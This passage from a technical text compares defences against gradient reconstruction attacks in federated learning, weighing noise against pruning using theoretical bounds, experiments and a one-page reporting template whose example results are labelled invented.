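where m is the number of neurons, φ is a non-linear function, and the server knows the weights aⱼ and wⱼ. Each record x has d values and each batch has B records. The upper bound says how large the error of one particular attack can be, and the lower bound says how small the error of any attack can be.

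The upper bound comes from an attack that Wang, Lee and Lei published in 2023. The gradient for aⱼ is

g(wⱼ) = Σ rᵢ φ(wⱼ·xᵢ),

where rᵢ is proportional to the model's error on record i. Each neuron therefore gives the attacker one measurement of the batch along a known random direction wⱼ. The attacker multiplies each measurement by a certain polynomial in wⱼ and averages over the neurons. For Gaussian weights, the result approximates

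Σ cᵢ xᵢ⊗xᵢ⊗xᵢ,

an array of all the products of three values from the same record, added up over the records with weights cᵢ. A plain sum of records hides the individual ones, but this array splits into separate records in only one way if the records are linearly independent. More neurons make the average more accurate, so four times as many neurons halve the bound on the error.

The table gives the bounds without constants or logarithmic factors. σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the gradient that the attacker sees, σ₀ is the noise the defence adds, ‖G‖ is the gradient's length, and C is the clipping limit.

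| Defence | This attack's error is at most | Any attack's error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | B√(d/m) | σ√(d/m) |
| Noise | (B + σ₀)√(d/m) | σ√(d/m) |
| Clipping | B√(d/m) | σ · max(1, ‖G‖/C) · √(d/m) |
| Dropout of a share p | B√(d/((1 − p)m)) | σ√(d/((1 − p)m)) |
| Pruning | Unknown | σ√(d/((1 − p̂)m)) |

For pruning, p̂ is the share of the gradient's sensitivity to the input that the pruned entries account for.

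The bounds depend on strong assumptions. The weights must be random, which is true at the start of training or if the server chooses them. All records must have length one, and the network must be wide compared with d. The batch can't be much larger than the fourth root of d, which is about seven for colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. The two bounds depend on d and m in the same way, but differ in how they depend on B and σ. Without noise, σ is zero, so the lower bound is also zero and therefore uninformative.

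This matters most for pruning, which adds no noise. The upper bound is unknown because the proof requires Gaussian weights, and the weights left after pruning by size are no longer Gaussian. The lack of a proof that the attack works isn't evidence that pruning protects the data. Liu and colleagues also predict that pruning hardly changes the lower bound until the pruned share reaches d/(d + 1), or 99.97 percent for the same photographs, because pruning removes the least informative entries first.

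Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024) object in *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* that pruning adds no randomness, so accurate reconstruction is possible in theory whenever the remaining entries outnumber the values in the input. Their CIFAR-10 model has 2.9 million parameters, so pruning 90 percent leaves about 290,000 exact gradient entries, while a batch of four images has 12,288 unknown pixel values.

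### Four attacks on each defence

For their experiment, Liu and colleagues attacked 50 CIFAR-10 images using a ResNet-18 that they had trained for one epoch. They assumed that the attacker knows the batch-normalisation statistics, and ran four attacks:

- The cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues.
- Their own attack, which extends the cosine attack. It first recovers the features that enter the final layers, using the method behind the upper bound, and then searches for images with those features.
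- CPA (the cocktail party attack), which recovers the features by separating mixed signals.
- Robbing the Fed, the attack described earlier in which the server inserts a layer whose neurons have different cutoffs.

For each defence setting, they kept the result of the attack with the lowest root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE). Their printed formula for a defence's strength is

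S_D = max over A: d(S, A(D(G))),

where d is the distance between the true data S and what attack A reconstructs from the defended gradient D(G). Taken literally, this picks the attack with the largest error, which is the weakest one. The formula should have "min" in place of "max", which is what the experiment uses.

The table lists the lowest RMSE for noise and pruning at two batch sizes, along with the final training loss. A higher RMSE means better protection, and a lower loss means the defence does less harm to training.

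| Defence | RMSE, batch of 2 | Loss, batch of 2 | RMSE, batch of 8 | Loss, batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.445 | 0.16 | 0.365 |
| Noise 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.769 | 0.16 | 0.343 |
| Noise 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.889 | 0.24 | 1.540 |
| Pruning 30% | 0.16 | 0.585 | 0.15 | 0.256 |
| Pruning 50% | 0.17 | 0.430 | 0.16 | 0.161 |
| Pruning 70% | 0.20 | 0.621 | 0.20 | 0.257 |
| Pruning 90% | 0.26 | 0.763 | 0.29 | 0.344 |
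| Pruning 99% | 0.27 | 1.020 | 0.29 | 0.725 |

With batches of two, the heaviest noise and the heaviest pruning give the same protection, 0.27, but the loss is 1.889 with noise and 1.020 with pruning. Noise of 0.01 and pruning of 90 percent have almost the same loss at both batch sizes, but pruning leaves a larger reconstruction error, 0.26 against 0.22 for batches of two and 0.29 against 0.16 for batches of eight. Liu and colleagues conclude that pruning is the best of the defences they tested.

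The experiment also shows why one attack isn't enough. With batches of eight and noise of 0.001, the researchers' own attack had an error of 0.19, while Robbing the Fed reached 0.16. With noise of 0.01, the gap grew to 0.29 against 0.16. If the researchers had run only their own attack, noise and pruning would have looked equally strong at equal loss.

### Whether pruning is the best defence

Pruning has an advantage only against attackers who alter the model. Like Robbing the Fed, Liu and colleagues' own attack and CPA need malicious changes to the model, though only small ones. Only the cosine attack works for a server that follows the protocol, and pruning has no advantage against it. At equal loss, the errors under that attack were 0.32 for noise and 0.28 for pruning with batches of two, and 0.31 for noise and 0.30 for pruning with batches of eight.

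Their strongest attack also loses its main advantage against heavy pruning. With batches of eight, the error in the recovered features rose from 0.175 without a defence to 0.425 with 70 percent pruned. With 90 percent pruned, their attack barely outperformed the cosine attack (0.29 against 0.30). They don't describe an attack that applies the same pruning to its own guesses, although that change greatly strengthened the attacks on pruning described earlier.

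Defences rank differently in other studies, depending on the attack and the measure. In the table, a higher LPIPS or a lower PSNR or SSIM means better protection.

| Test | Measure | Pruning | Gaussian noise | Better protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, cosine attack | LPIPS | 0.029 | 0.268 | Noise |
| Xue and colleagues, Robbing the Fed | LPIPS | 0.523 | 0.023 | Pruning |
| Luo and colleagues, cosine attack that copies the pruning, CIFAR-10 | PSNR | 19.3 | 12.8 | Noise |
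| Luo and colleagues, cosine attack, vision transformer on ImageNet | PSNR | 10.0 | 11.7 | Pruning |
| The same test | SSIM | 0.32 | 0.28 | Noise |
| The same test | LPIPS | 0.56 | 0.66 | Noise |

Xue and colleagues explain their first two results by how the attacks work. The cosine attack can use the large entries that pruning leaves intact. Robbing the Fed subtracts the gradients of neighbouring neurons, which goes wrong when pruning has removed some of them. Noise, however, may partly cancel out when the server adds up many entries. A server that knows about the pruning could try to choose weights that keep the entries it needs large. Neither Xue and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues describe testing a defence against such a server.

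Noise is also weaker against an attacker who prepares for it. *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the learned attack that Luo and colleagues later ran against SVDefense. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.1, which earlier researchers had considered sufficient, the attack's MSE was as low as 0.012, while that of older attacks was close to 0.1 or higher. The learned attack also outperformed the older ones against pruning. The classifiers were small, with at most 270,000 parameters.

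The case against pruning is also incomplete, because noise often reduces accuracy more than pruning does. In Luo and colleagues' test on recognising spoken keywords, Gaussian noise reduced accuracy from 78.0 to 53.5 percent. None of these studies compares pruning and noise at equal test accuracy using attacks adapted to both. Until one does, a developer can treat pruning as a way to disrupt some servers that alter the model, with little loss of accuracy, but shouldn't rely on it against a server that knows pruning is in use.

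### Training loss as a measure of cost

Training loss measures how well a model fits the records it was trained on, but users care about how well it handles new ones. A model that memorises its training data can have a very low training loss and leak a great deal of that data. Comparing defences by training loss would be especially unfair to RelaxLoss, which deliberately keeps that loss high. Liu and colleagues report no test accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show how much each defence reduces useful performance.

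Their losses also vary in ways that are hard to attribute to the defences. With batches of two, pruning 30 percent gives a higher loss than pruning 50 percent (0.585 against 0.430), although it removes less. Chance differences between training runs may be responsible, in which case a match such as 0.763 and 0.769 is less exact than it looks. The losses also differ between attack batch sizes, although Liu and colleagues state a single training batch size of 64. They give no loss for an undefended model, so readers can't calculate how much each defence added to the loss.

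Chen and colleagues design their defences using a different measure, the expected fall in the loss after one training step. For pruning, this is proportional to the sum of the squares of the gradient entries that remain. If the gradient is (3, 1) and the participant prunes the smaller entry, the expected fall goes from 10 units to 9. Noise averages to zero, so the expected fall is still 10 however strong the noise is. Chen and colleagues therefore measure the harm from noise by how much the loss varies after the step. One can use each measure to tune its own defence, but not to compare noise with pruning.

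An evaluator should report test accuracy averaged over several complete training runs, along with the spread across runs and the accuracy without the defence. Overall accuracy can hide a serious loss, so the report should also give results for the cases that matter most, such as the share of pneumonia patients a classifier detects. It should also include computing time. Luo and colleagues found that adding noise made training two to three times slower on two types of small computer.

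### A one-page report

The form below puts the leakage, the trade-offs made to limit it and the test conditions on one page. The example continues the six-hospital case, and all its results are invented.

| Item | What to state | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Method and exact settings | Each hospital clips its update and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the clipping limit |
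| Attacker | What the attacker sees, knows, can alter and wants | Worst case: the contractor and one hospital, who alter the weights, know the defence and want a chosen patient's X-rays. Realistic case: the contractor alone, who follows the protocol |
| Attacks and tuning | Every attack, how it was adapted, the search over settings and a check without the defence | Division, Robbing the Fed and gradient matching adapted to clipping and noise over all rounds; 40 settings each, tuned on separate X-rays. Without noise, the best attack matched 240 of 300 canary patients |
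| Measures | Definition of success, fixed in advance, and the prior-only baseline | A match is closer than 99.9% of pairs of X-rays from different patients. Baseline: 0 of 300 |
| Ordinary records | Number tested and result, with an upper limit if there were no successes | Worst case: 0 of 300 randomly chosen patients, so the average rate is below 1% with 95% confidence |
| Worst records | Results for canaries and natural outliers | Worst case: 12 of 300 canary patients over five training runs, and 2 of 40 real patients with rare implants. Realistic case: none of either group |
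| Bound | Upper limit on any attack, with its prior and assumptions | Practically 100% for picking the patient from 50 known people, so the bound rules out nothing |
| Cost | Test accuracy with and without the defence, important subgroups and computing time | Accuracy 89.5% instead of 91.0%, averaged over five runs; pneumonia cases detected 85% instead of 88%; training takes 10% longer |
| Comparison at equal accuracy | The strongest alternative, attacked just as thoroughly | Pruning tuned to 89.5% accuracy: 45 of 300 canary patients matched in the worst case |
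| Untested conditions | Changes that could invalidate the result | Publishing the final model, deleting a patient's data, higher-resolution X-rays, and generators trained on images from the same scanners |
| Conclusion | The narrowest claim that the results support | The noise leaks less than pruning at this accuracy but does not protect unusual patients from a server that alters the model. The hospitals need more noise, or must enforce the conditions of the realistic case |
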